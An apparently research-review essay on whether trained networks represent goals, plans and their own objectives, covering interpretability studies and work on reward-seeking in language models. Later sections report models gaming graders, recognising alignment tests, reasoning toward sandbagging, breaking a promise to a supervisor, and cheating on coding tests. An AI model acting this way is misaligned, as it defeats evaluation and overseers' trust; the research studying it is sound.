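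The researchers first built a replacement model that imitates parts of the original with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. In the original model, the researchers then suppressed these two features and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word. The same intervention had no effect at any other token they tried, so the size of the intervention alone can't explain the result.

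This is good evidence that the model selects possible last words before it writes the line. Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that it uses them to compose the words leading up to the last one. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans. The method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are successes.

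"Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the intervention changed the ending the model was writing towards but not the requirement that it rhyme. The fact that two candidates were active also doesn't show that the model compared finished lines and picked the better one.

### What the networks represent

The four cases provide evidence for different things:

| Network | Where to end up | Steps on the way | Comparison of plans | Success across different goals |
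| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | Target squares | Yes | Yes, partly by a proxy | Not shown |
| Maze | Location of the cheese | Not tested | Not tested | Not shown |
| Chess | Not tested separately | Some future moves | Some evidence | Not shown |
| Language model | Last word of the line | Some evidence | Candidates, but no clear comparison | Not shown |

The last column isn't surprising for the three game-playing networks, since each had only one kind of goal in training. A network can plan well for such a goal without representing it as a goal.

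Suppose an agent has to reach a red lamp in a maze. Its network has one activation for each open square. Fixed weights set the activation to 1 wherever there is a red lamp. On each tick, the activation of every other square becomes 0.9 times the highest activation among its neighbours. After enough ticks, a square d steps from the nearest lamp has an activation of 0.9ᵈ. The agent always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest activation, so it takes a shortest route, even in a maze it has never seen.

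These activations represent where the lamp is and how soon the agent can reach it from each square. The fact that the agent is looking for red lamps is fixed in the weights that turn "red lamp" into 1, and the activations don't represent it. An agent that looks for blue lamps would need different weights there, though the rest of the network could stay the same.

Probing and patching can't find a goal that never varies. Suppose one activation stood for "the goal is a red lamp". It would have the same value in every maze, so a probe would have no contrasting examples to learn from, and patching would replace the value with an identical one. Ablating it might stop the agent, but so might ablating any other constant the network relies on.

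In a reasonable sense, the weights represent the goal, because someone who understood them could work out what it is. But this doesn't give the agent a way to consider other goals. Dittadi and Bolander could make their planner put boxes next to the targets by changing its goal test. The trained Sokoban network has no known part that someone could replace to change its goal in this way. A researcher might be able to insert false targets into the channels that track target squares, but the goal would still be to put boxes on whatever squares those channels marked as targets.

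Taufeeque and colleagues make the larger claim that their network proves that mesa-optimisers exist, meaning trained systems that pursue goals by internal reasoning. Their evidence of internal planning is strong, and the network pursues a goal in the sense that it searches for ways to reach a fixed kind of outcome. But it could do this without representing how plans relate to goals in general.

Suppose the lamp agent also receives an instruction naming a colour, and its network sets a square to 1 only if the lamp there is that colour. The goal then varies between attempts, so the network's activations must carry information about it. Researchers can look for that information and try to move it.

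### Transplanting success from one goal to another

A stronger test would take the representation of success from one goal and insert it while the agent pursues another. The earlier maze agent's instruction names one of twelve combinations of colour and shape, three of which its designer held out of training. Suppose the agent also has to press one of two buttons to report whether the object in front of it matches the instruction, and a light shows which button currently means "match".

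The researcher first needs a vector for success that doesn't simply stand for a red cross. Let h(i, o) be the average activations when the instruction is i and the object is o. One candidate is

v = [h(red cross, red cross) − h(red cross, blue ring)] − [h(black square, red cross) − h(black square, blue ring)].

The first bracket compares a match with a mismatch, but it also includes the difference between seeing a red cross and seeing a blue ring. The second bracket measures that difference under an instruction that neither object fits. Subtracting the second bracket from the first cancels any effect of the object alone. The effect of each instruction alone cancels within its bracket.

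The researcher then changes the instruction to "red ring", one of the held-out goals, and puts a blue cross in front of the agent. Adding v should make the agent report a match. If a red ring is there instead, subtracting v should make it report a mismatch. Vectors of the same size that carry other information, such as the colour of the walls, shouldn't have these effects.

The light is there to rule out the simpler explanation that the vector means "press the left button". Such a vector would transfer perfectly from one goal to another, just as the channels for the next move gave the best control over the Sokoban network. When the light reverses the buttons, it would still make the agent press left, whereas a vector that meant "this matches the instruction" would make the agent press right.

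Reporting on an object is still simpler than judging a plan. The researcher could test whether the agent can judge a plan by showing it a drawn route and asking whether the route ends at the named target. The researcher would derive the vector from routes to red crosses and test it on routes to red rings. Routes that reach the target and routes that miss it should have the same range of lengths and shapes, so that the vector can't simply represent a short or simple route.

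Related transplants have worked for other kinds of information. Patching the maze agent transferred information about the cheese's location from one maze to another, though the goal stayed the same. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its Texas features and activated California features found with a similar question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The steps that lead from a state to its capital therefore also worked with the transplanted state. A success transplant would similarly test whether later steps can use "this works" when it comes from a different goal.

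A failed transplant would be harder to interpret. The researcher might have chosen the wrong layer, or the network might represent success in a way that adding a vector can't reproduce. But if the agent handled the held-out goals well, and transplants worked between different mazes with the same goal but failed between goals at every layer, it would be more likely that the agent judges success separately for each goal, or combines the parts of an instruction without forming a common signal for success.

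## Has the system noticed regularities in its own objective?

In a transplant test, the agent's goal comes from an instruction that the network can read, and is separate from the rewards that shaped the network. Over millions of attempts, a network may learn what its training tends to reward, and it may or may not use this when it chooses.

Suppose three models learn to write programs, and an automatic grader gives higher scores to programs with short functions. All three end up writing short functions. The first does it out of habit. The second has the same habit and can also tell which programs will score higher, but it doesn't use this information when it writes. The third writes short functions because it expects them to score higher.

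| Test | Habit only | Habit and knowledge of the grader | Aims at the grader's approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write an ordinary program | Short functions | Short functions | Short functions |
| Predict which of two programs will score higher | Guesses | Correct | Correct |
| Write a program after learning that the grader now prefers long functions | Short functions | Short functions | Long functions |

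A tester can learn nothing here from ordinary performance, and a quiz about the grader doesn't separate the second model from the third. To separate them, the tester has to give them new information about the grader without further training, because training could change the habit itself.

Another weakness of the quiz is that a model may pass it because it has read about code graders, without having learned anything from its own rewards. So for each experiment, it matters whether the model inferred the pattern from training or read a description of it, and whether its answers about itself would be just as true of other models.

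### Reward as a training signal or a target

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we shouldn't think of the agent that training produces as trying to maximise reward, although textbooks often describe reinforcement learners that way. On his account, a reward for picking up trash strengthens the parts of the network that recognise trash, seek it out and put it away, but doesn't teach the network how good a tidy room is. He concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents won't come to value the reward signal intrinsically and primarily.

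One of the simplest training rules shows what he means. After an action a in state s that earns reward R, the rule changes each weight w by

Δw = α × R × ∂ log π(a|s)/∂w,

where π(a|s) is the probability the agent gave to that action and α sets the size of the step. Suppose an agent at a fork sees a coin on the left, and a single weight z gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) of going towards the coin. It starts with z = 0, so the probability is 50%. With α = 1, going left for a reward of 1 raises z to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 10 would have raised z to 5 and the probability to 99.3%. The reward only scales the change. The agent has no input for it, so if someone switched the rewards off after training, the agent would go on heading for coins.

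Other learners fit this description less well. The Q-learner in the corridor compared its estimates of future reward before every move, so its choices depended partly on predicted reward. But if the designer moved the reward from the office to the coffee machine, the Q-learner couldn't use that information to update its estimates. It would have to try the new arrangement first.

Timing also favours concrete targets over reward. When the agent chooses, the coin is on the screen but the reward hasn't arrived. Training can therefore strengthen "go to the coin" early on. Once this works reliably, few errors remain from which the agent could learn to predict reward and act on the prediction. Similarly, Brown and Young's maze agents learned less about a new feature when an old one already led them to the target.

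The main reply is that a system that understands its training well could do better by aiming at reward wherever reward and the task differ. Suppose the grader rewards completing the task in 95% of cases and something else in the rest. A model that always completes the task earns the reward 95% of the time. A model that works out what the grader will reward, and does that, earns the reward as often as it is right about the grader. If it is right 90% of the time, it does worse than the first model, and training will tend to discourage this approach. If it is right 99% of the time, it does better. If the grader always rewarded the completed task, aiming at reward would have no advantage.

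The argument from timing is also weaker for language models than for game-playing agents. The reward still comes after the action, but a language model has read about tests, scores and graders, and its instructions often contain hints about how someone will check its work. So when it chooses an action, the fact that a grader will run certain tests can be as available to it as the coin is to a game-playing agent. Turner's argument shows that reward doesn't have to become an agent's target, but whether it does in a particular system is an empirical question.

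### Inferring an aim from one's own habits

Ruthenis proposes in *Value Formation* that a capable agent that doesn't aim at reward would infer its aims from its own habits. His account starts with an agent that has a world model and many heuristics, which are simple rules that favor an action when some feature of the situation appears. With these heuristics, the agent gets perhaps half of the possible reward. The environment is too complex for fixed rules to do much better, so training adds a general search procedure. This procedure takes the world model and a target, such as "the door is open", and returns the actions that come closest to achieving it.

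Training could make reward the target of the search, but Ruthenis thinks it usually wouldn't. The world model may have no term for whatever earns reward, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. Even if it has one, building the target may take many small changes, and training makes a change only if it helps immediately. A search aimed directly at reward would also bypass the heuristics and lose the knowledge they encode. For example, a person may tense up at a rustle in a forest at night without ever having put into words the reason for the habit, which is that predators sometimes cause such sounds.

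The search therefore has to draw on the heuristics, but it can't read them directly. In Ruthenis's model, the heuristics share only the world model and a channel that carries how strongly each one applies. So the search records when each one becomes active and which ones suppress each other, and it checks what they would recommend in imagined situations. From the reaction to rustling, it might infer the aim "avoid being ambushed". The agent can then plan with this aim, for instance by not camping beside a noisy waterfall. It can also ignore rustling in a forest that it knows has no predators.

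Next, the agent merges the aims it has inferred. Ruthenis calls this value compilation. Suppose one habit keeps 10 litres of water in tank A and another keeps 20 litres in tank B. The agent may conclude that together they serve to keep 30 litres in store. If tank A then springs a leak, the agent will put all 30 litres in tank B, although neither habit included doing that. If the agent can't find a common purpose, it trades the aims off according to how strongly the underlying heuristics apply. If a merged aim repeatedly conflicts with another, the agent can split it and look for a different combination.

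The tank example also shows how the inference can go wrong. The rule "Keep twice as much in B as in A" fits both habits equally well, but it would allow the store to shrink to 3 litres. Ruthenis accepts that several final aims may fit the same heuristics and that the order of experiences can determine which one an agent infers. For example, someone who enjoys pictures of spiders for years before meeting one may develop a different attitude to spiders from someone who encounters both at once.

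An agent of this kind notices regularities in its own habits, which may differ from those in its rewards. When every target had exactly two switches on, the tally-keeper still rated the setting with all ten off highest, so anyone who inferred its aim from its ratings would get it wrong. Similarly, the CoinRun agent would probably conclude that it was trying to reach the end of the level.

Several commenters under the post dispute the later steps. One sees no reason why the search would take control from the heuristics, which could keep using the search as a tool, and doubts that a capable agent needs a single aim that it maximises everywhere. Ruthenis replies that merged aims work better in unfamiliar conditions. A person who knows only the norms of one society is lost in another, but a person who has worked out that the norms exist to make people happy can find out what makes people happy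 in the new place. This explains why merging its aims would be useful to the agent, but doesn't show that training would lead it to do so.

Another objection is that if heuristics already do well in training, there is little for training to correct, so nothing would push the network to represent what the heuristics are for. Ruthenis agrees that this holds for an agent trained in one society, but says it doesn't hold for an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar ones. His account therefore depends on variety in training, much as his argument about a thousand games does.

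An agent that already plans to protect some aim has a reason to resist any merger that would drop it, which raises the question of why early aims would give way to later ones. Ruthenis answers that a search started to solve one problem, such as escaping from danger, doesn't take into account what targets later searches will get. But he accepts that this replacement may stop partway, as it does in people who keep to moral rules even when a more general principle requires breaking one.

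The account is a theoretical model, and evidence from the best-understood networks doesn't yet support its distinctive step. The Sokoban network searches for plans, but nobody has shown that it studies its own heuristics. Language models may be easier to test because they can reason about goals in words. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* notes that an agent working on a long task has to keep checking what each subgoal is for. When it returns to the user's request, it might ask what that is for too. As of September 2025, the essay reported no experiments that directly studied what happens then. The closest, from 2024, tested only whether models moved sensibly from a subgoal back to the goal above it.

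### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk about people and animals, de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. On his view, the mind represents this quantity and tries to achieve as much of it as it can, so reward is neither the target nor just a force that reshapes the agent.

He wants to explain how reward can seem to be both the signal that drives learning and what people ultimately want. In standard models of learning, which resemble Q-learning, the reward signal updates estimates of value. For example, a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese comes to value the sound. The signal has to be simple enough for evolution to build in. But if it is also what people ultimately want, then science and love are only ways of triggering it, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that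 triggers it directly. The opposite view, that reward is the achievement of whatever goals a person has acquired, has trouble explaining how people learn those goals, since learning already needs a target.

De Font-Reaulx compares reward with sight. Light on the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object and not the retina. Likewise, a pleasant taste changes an estimate of how good the food is. Formally, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value of each outcome. The agent holds probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them by Bayes' rule after every signal.

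Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that nourishing food is good and that sweet food is good. It assumes that the signal appears 90% of the time after good food and 10% of the time after other food. Ripe fruit is both nourishing and sweet, so a signal after eating it doesn't change the probabilities. Lentil stew is nourishing but not sweet, so one signal after eating it raises the probability of "nourishing" from 50% to 90%.

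This also explains why a rational agent wouldn't press the button. The button produces the signal whichever hypothesis is true, so an agent that knows this learns nothing from the signal. De Font-Reaulx compares the signal to an optical illusion that people can correct for once they know how it works.

The same arithmetic shows that the process fails if nourishment is what matters but the signal responds to sugar. The stew will usually produce no signal, and after two such meals the agent's probability that nourishment is what matters falls to about 1%. De Font-Reaulx gives this kind of case himself. His guarantee that the agent will find the right answer holds only if the model of how signals arise is correct and the signals don't systematically mislead.

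An agent could add a third hypothesis, that nourishment is good but the signal tracks sugar. No series of signals would distinguish this from "sweet food is good", because both predict the same signals. The agent needs some other source of information about what its signals mean, and the theory doesn't supply one. The theory does clearly describe a system that represents a pattern in its rewards as information about its own objective. An ordinary reinforcement learner updates its estimates in the same way without needing that representation.

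### Asking models what they have learned

Language models allow a more direct test, because a researcher can train one to behave in some way and then ask it to describe itself. Betley and colleagues did this in 2025. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions and then asked the models how they were inclined to choose between two lotteries. The models called themselves risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another example, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code described the code it writes as insecure.

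The models learned from examples, with no description of the pattern and no reward for particular choices. The objective of this kind of training is to reproduce the examples, so a pattern in the examples is also a pattern in the objective. In reinforcement learning, a pattern in the agent's behaviour can differ from what the objective rewards. If the CoinRun agent could describe its behaviour accurately, its description would be that it goes right, which would give the wrong impression of what its training rewarded.

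General knowledge about language models doesn't easily explain the answers, because the models described traits that fine-tuning had just given them. A follow-up by Plunkett and colleagues makes this explanation even less likely. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that they fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. When choosing between flats, for example, a model might give natural light a large positive weight and ceiling height a small negative one. Because the weights were random, knowing what people usually want in a flat wouldn't help a model report them. The models could still report their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made the reports better.

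A model might still give an accurate report without examining itself. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks by adding only a fixed vector to their activations, and the models sometimes still described themselves correctly. Such a vector can't store a record of past decisions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets the result as a sign that the reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. That may be right, but the result could also occur if the vector simply made both risky choices and risk-related words more likely. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that the smallest kind of adapter, a set of added weights, was enough to produce such self-descriptions, and that they were specific to one domain.

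The same doubt applies to broader judgements. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data known to cause widespread harmful behaviour, then on data known to reverse it. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the first stage than before it or after the second. Because the ratings changed with the behaviour, they could be useful as a warning. But a model that has become more likely to produce hostile text may also produce a hostile description of itself without having noticed anything about its behaviour.

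Models' descriptions of traits that nobody has deliberately given them are much less reliable. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models did things such as giving in to pushback, misusing a tool or lying under pressure. They used nine evaluations with varying conditions, asked the models to predict their own rates, and compared the predictions with what happened:

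| What the model predicted | Correlation with its behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Its own behaviour | 0.04 |
| Its own behaviour, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The behaviour of capable AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |

The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 8% of the variation. A model's own answers also predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did. So what little the models got right seems to come from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Larger models showed no detectable advantage specific to predicting their own behaviour.

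These results appear to conflict with Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024), in which models predicted their own hypothetical behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. One difference is that Binder and colleagues had trained the models to make such predictions. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to make narrow predictions, but the gains didn't transfer broadly, and the training changed the behaviour being predicted. In the studies by Betley and Plunkett, the models had unusual traits for which a generic answer would have been wrong. A model may therefore have access to a strong tendency that recent training gave it but little access to its ordinary ones. Asking a model about models in general as well as about itself provides a baseline, and only the difference between the two results should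 count as self-knowledge.

### Reasoning about how they are graded

A model may also bring up its objective without being asked. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied part of the capability training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before it had any safety training. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers could count how often o3 considered feedback or oversight that was not part of the scenario. They call this metagaming.

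Metagaming became more common during this training, in tests of both capability and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). In the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on tests of this kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because in a task that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

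The reasoning also depended on the model's incentives. In one version of a test, the researchers told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above a threshold. In another, they told it that it would not be deployed if it scored below the threshold. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to do badly on purpose. If the model had merely developed a habit of mentioning tests, this reasoning would probably have increased in both versions.

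The model may not have inferred the grading rules from its rewards, even though nobody described the grading to it. Its guesses about what would earn reward became more varied, and some were wrong. A model can recognise an alignment test and still wrongly infer that the test rewards following instructions regardless of the consequences. The guesses could easily have come from text about training and evaluation in its training data. Reinforcement seems to have strengthened the practice of trying to work out how an environment is scored, which is useful in many environments whose scoring rules have little else in common.

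*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* supports the same conclusion. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions. In other environments, it would often correctly identify an alignment test, reason about it at length and then choose the misaligned action anyway. This is evidence against the idea that the model was mainly trying to detect tests so that it could behave well.

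Similar reasoning also appears outside artificial tests. One reply in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* says that the model's reasoning in ordinary coding tasks often focuses heavily on what the grader might check, but leaves open whether this serves some further purpose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in August 2026 that the agents in a real incident that July seemed to be mainly trying to understand how they were scored.

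*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes this interpretation, objecting that "outside the scenario" isn't a well-defined category for a language model. It also reports that it is nearly impossible to get Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, to act on observations that should matter to it if its goal were to satisfy a user or a judge. Its behaviour looks more like an overpowering urge. This is the difference between the first and last columns of the opening table. Counting a model's remarks about graders can't show which column it fits, because it may mention the grader and then act out of habit, or act on a guess about the grader without writing it down.

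Written reasoning can also become less informative. In the task about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts at the end of this training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

### Changing what a model believes about the grader

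A researcher can test whether information about the grader affects behaviour by changing the information and keeping the task the same. Marks and colleagues took a step toward this in 2025. They trained a model on documents describing the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and then tested it on biases held out from training. The model behaved in line with those biases.

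The meaning of such a result depends on what the researchers hold out. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to responses with rhymes, bullet points and mentions of the weather. If a language model has practised the first two and only read about the third, using the third suggests a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. If it has never read about the third, it can't infer that bias, because higher scores for rhymes and bullet points don't imply higher scores for mentioning the weather. Researchers can therefore use text about the biases to test whether the model has the general aim, but not to show that it would have discovered a bias from rewards alone.

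Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They define a belief as information that the model acts on as if it were true. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described what graders prefer. None of these documents showed a model acting on the preferences, because the fine-tuned models could then have imitated that behaviour.

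Stating the preference in the instructions would have been less reliable. In some transcripts, models recognised such a statement as a test. One model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice.

Changing one belief at a time didn't work either. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership would want to follow EU law, and adopted the style. They therefore gave each model two opposing beliefs, for example that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative, and gave a second copy the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, their measure is

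logit R(grader prefers f, users don't) − logit R(users prefer f, grader doesn't),

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers suspect that this training didn't fully work, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

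Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four stages of o3's capability training, with 36 fine-tuned copies of each. The tendency to side with the grader over users, the leadership or EU law grew during training. Results changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. If the later versions had just been better at absorbing documents, we would expect a similar increase in those conflicts too.

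In a further experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. The documents set the grader against the leadership on whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
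| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second at the early stage, and about 68 times as high at the late stage. The 87% was close to the rate before the researchers added any documents, so most of the late model's shift came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This would make sense if the model had already been acting as though the grader rewarded finished tasks, although the experiment doesn't show how it came to do so.

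Results from models that had learned to cheat on coding tests help separate the effects of reward from those of text. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained two such models by rewarding any solution that passed. On one choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. The models learned the grader's preferences from the documents, which never mentioned the cheating. Training with reward seems to have increased how much the models act on those preferences.

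This is good evidence that some models use beliefs about their grader, as in the last column of the opening table. The evidence comes mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend over training comes from a single run. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The method can't be used to determine whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, or to identify the exact concept involved. In a comment on the distinction, Meinke, one of the paper's authors, lists several questions that a reward-seeking model might reason about, such as what the grader wants or what will update its weights. He counts all of them as thinking about the grading process and optimising for it, rather than just taking actions that happen to earn reward.

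Evidence from inside a network comes closer to showing that a model learned about its grading during training. Højmark and colleagues cite results that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew over training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was using the representation. Yet a model could judge how exploitable many environments are from their appearance and its general knowledge. A stricter test would use environments that look alike at first and differ only in what the grader accepts. If a probe could tell them apart after training but not before, the model must have learned the difference from its own attempts and their rewards.

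## Does the representation appear only above some level of capability?

Finding a representation in one large model doesn't show that a smaller model would lack it. To test the claim that an agent can learn the property "only if it is sophisticated enough", researchers have to compare systems that differ in one aspect of capability but are otherwise as similar as possible.

### Varying one resource at a time

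A researcher could train ten versions of the maze agent that receives instructions such as "red cross", using the same mazes and instructions and changing only the number of units in the network. Other experiments could vary the network's memory, its training time or the amount of computation it does before each move.

The researcher then separately measures, in each version, whether a probe can decode "this object matches the instruction" on held-out instructions, whether intervening on that representation changes the agent's choices, and how often the agent succeeds.

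| What appears first as the network grows | What this would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| The representation | Networks too small to use the property can still represent it |
| Success at the task | Small networks succeed in another way, or the probe misses their representation |
| Both at the same size | The property may be what makes success possible |

The claim predicts that the representation and its use will appear together, but this result can easily be an accident of which network sizes the researcher tested. If the representation appears at twice the original size and the network starts using it at eight times, someone who tests only the original and a version ten times larger will see both appear together.

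Larger networks also give a probe more activations to work with, so its accuracy may rise with size even if the network represents nothing new. Probing an untrained network of each size shows how much of the rise comes from the extra activations.

Comparisons between commercial models rarely meet this standard. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, were the best at reporting on their internal states. But it also notes that Claude models differ in many ways, so the cause is hard to identify.

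### Planned words in language models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) compared five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" first, so its choice of the next word has to depend on a later one.

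They distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce context that suits the word, such as the right article.

The two smallest models always wrote "a". The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters did progressively better, and the one with 14 billion got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The smaller models could sometimes predict the later word but still failed to make the earlier word agree with it. In a similar task, they could compute how many dogs were left but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

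Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word even in the 4-billion and 8-billion models. When these models failed, multiplying the features' activations by five made the article "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help, so the models already had a connection from the planned word to the article. But far fewer planning features were active when these models failed than when they succeeded, whereas the 14-billion model had many active in both cases. The mechanism seems to become reliable gradually rather than appear at a particular size.

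Rhyming couplets gave a different result. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed features for its rhyme and strengthened features for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. To test whether the model had chosen the words before the rhyme to suit it, they removed the last word and had the steered model fill it in again. It produced the new rhyme about as often from the original line as from the line it had written while steered.

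So these models had a target but showed little sign of choosing steps that led to it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each task needs its own mechanism, and that models may learn it only after running out of simpler ways to reduce their errors. The 14-billion-parameter model planned for articles but seldom for couplets, so the ability to plan did not emerge at the same model size for every task.

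Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated representation from use more directly. They studied couplets in three model families, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters. They used probes to predict the final rhyming word from the activations at the line break and, for comparison, from those at the first word of the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, accuracy was higher at the line break by 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and by 38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the line break had a clear advantage only in the largest model.

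Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the best layer, this made Gemma-3-27B produce the other couplet's rhyme 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though a probe could decode the rhyme at the line break. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in these two models, so they used the rhyme information from that word rather than from the line break.

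The information can therefore be present at the line break without being used. Size alone doesn't determine when a model starts using it, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. But the main results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at Gemma's best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The information may also have reached the line break because the model attends to the rhyming word. This makes the result weaker evidence about "achieves the goal", which a network can't copy from its input in the same way.

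### Memory and training time

The number of parameters may be the wrong measure of sophistication. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, trained networks to learn new tasks from examples. They made each task from pictures of handwritten digits by applying a random transformation to the pixels and shuffling the labels, so in one task every "3" might be labelled "7". The network saw a series of labelled pictures from one task and had to label the next.

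A simple network given only one picture at a time could fit more tasks as it grew, roughly in proportion to its size, but it couldn't handle new ones. A transformer given the whole series of pictures switched to a different method once it was large enough and had trained on enough tasks, and could then learn new tasks from their examples. After training only on digits, it could even learn tasks made from pictures of clothing.

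Kirsch and colleagues found that memory predicted success better than the number of parameters did, even though the threshold looks like one in size. Memory here means the numbers that carry information from the examples to the prediction. A transformer keeps separate activations for every example at every layer, so with 4 layers and 256 numbers per example in each, it has 102,400 numbers for 100 examples. A recurrent network with a state of 512 numbers has to fit everything it learns from the 100 examples into those 512. Doubling the state roughly quadruples the weights that update it, so a recurrent network can have many parameters but little memory.

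Different kinds of network with similar amounts of memory performed similarly, even though their parameter counts differed markedly. In one comparison, after seeing 99 labelled digits, a transformer classified the next one correctly 73.7% of the time and an LSTM, a common recurrent network, 25.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A tester who ranked these networks by parameter count could easily misjudge which ones could learn the general method.

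The amount of training can also create a misleading threshold. In one run, the error barely fell for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. Someone who stopped at 30,000 would have concluded that the network couldn't learn the method. The long delay disappeared when the researchers used one particular labelling more often than the others, so a slight change in the data let the same network learn the method much earlier.

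Kirsch and colleagues suspect that memorising a little first helps the network find the general method, but memorisation isn't always necessary. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained networks on sequences in which each symbol depended on the one before. With enough different training tasks, the networks abruptly learned a method that generalised, without memorising first.

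More computation at decision time doesn't always make a representation easier to find either. Linear probes became worse at predicting GPT-OSS-20B's success when it reasoned for longer. Nonlinear probes only partly solve this problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that they lost even more accuracy than linear probes when predicting the model's success rate instead of a single success or failure.

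### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Researchers call a language model's ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears suddenly as models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning as an example. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these sudden gains come from the way researchers score the models.

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and the plan succeeds only if all ten do. The probability that the whole plan succeeds is the step probability raised to the tenth power:

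| Success per step | Success of whole plan | Gain from one more percentage point per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02 points |
| 80% | 11% | 1.4 points |
| 90% | 35% | 4.1 points |
| 95% | 60% | 6.6 points |

A model that gets each step right half the time has a 91% chance of completing none of 100 ten-step plans. A tester who looked only at completed plans might conclude that the model had no representation of what makes plans succeed. If larger models then reached 80%, 90% and 95% accuracy per step, the ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though accuracy per step had been improving all along. Scoring each step, or recording the probability the model gives to the right step, would reveal the earlier progress.

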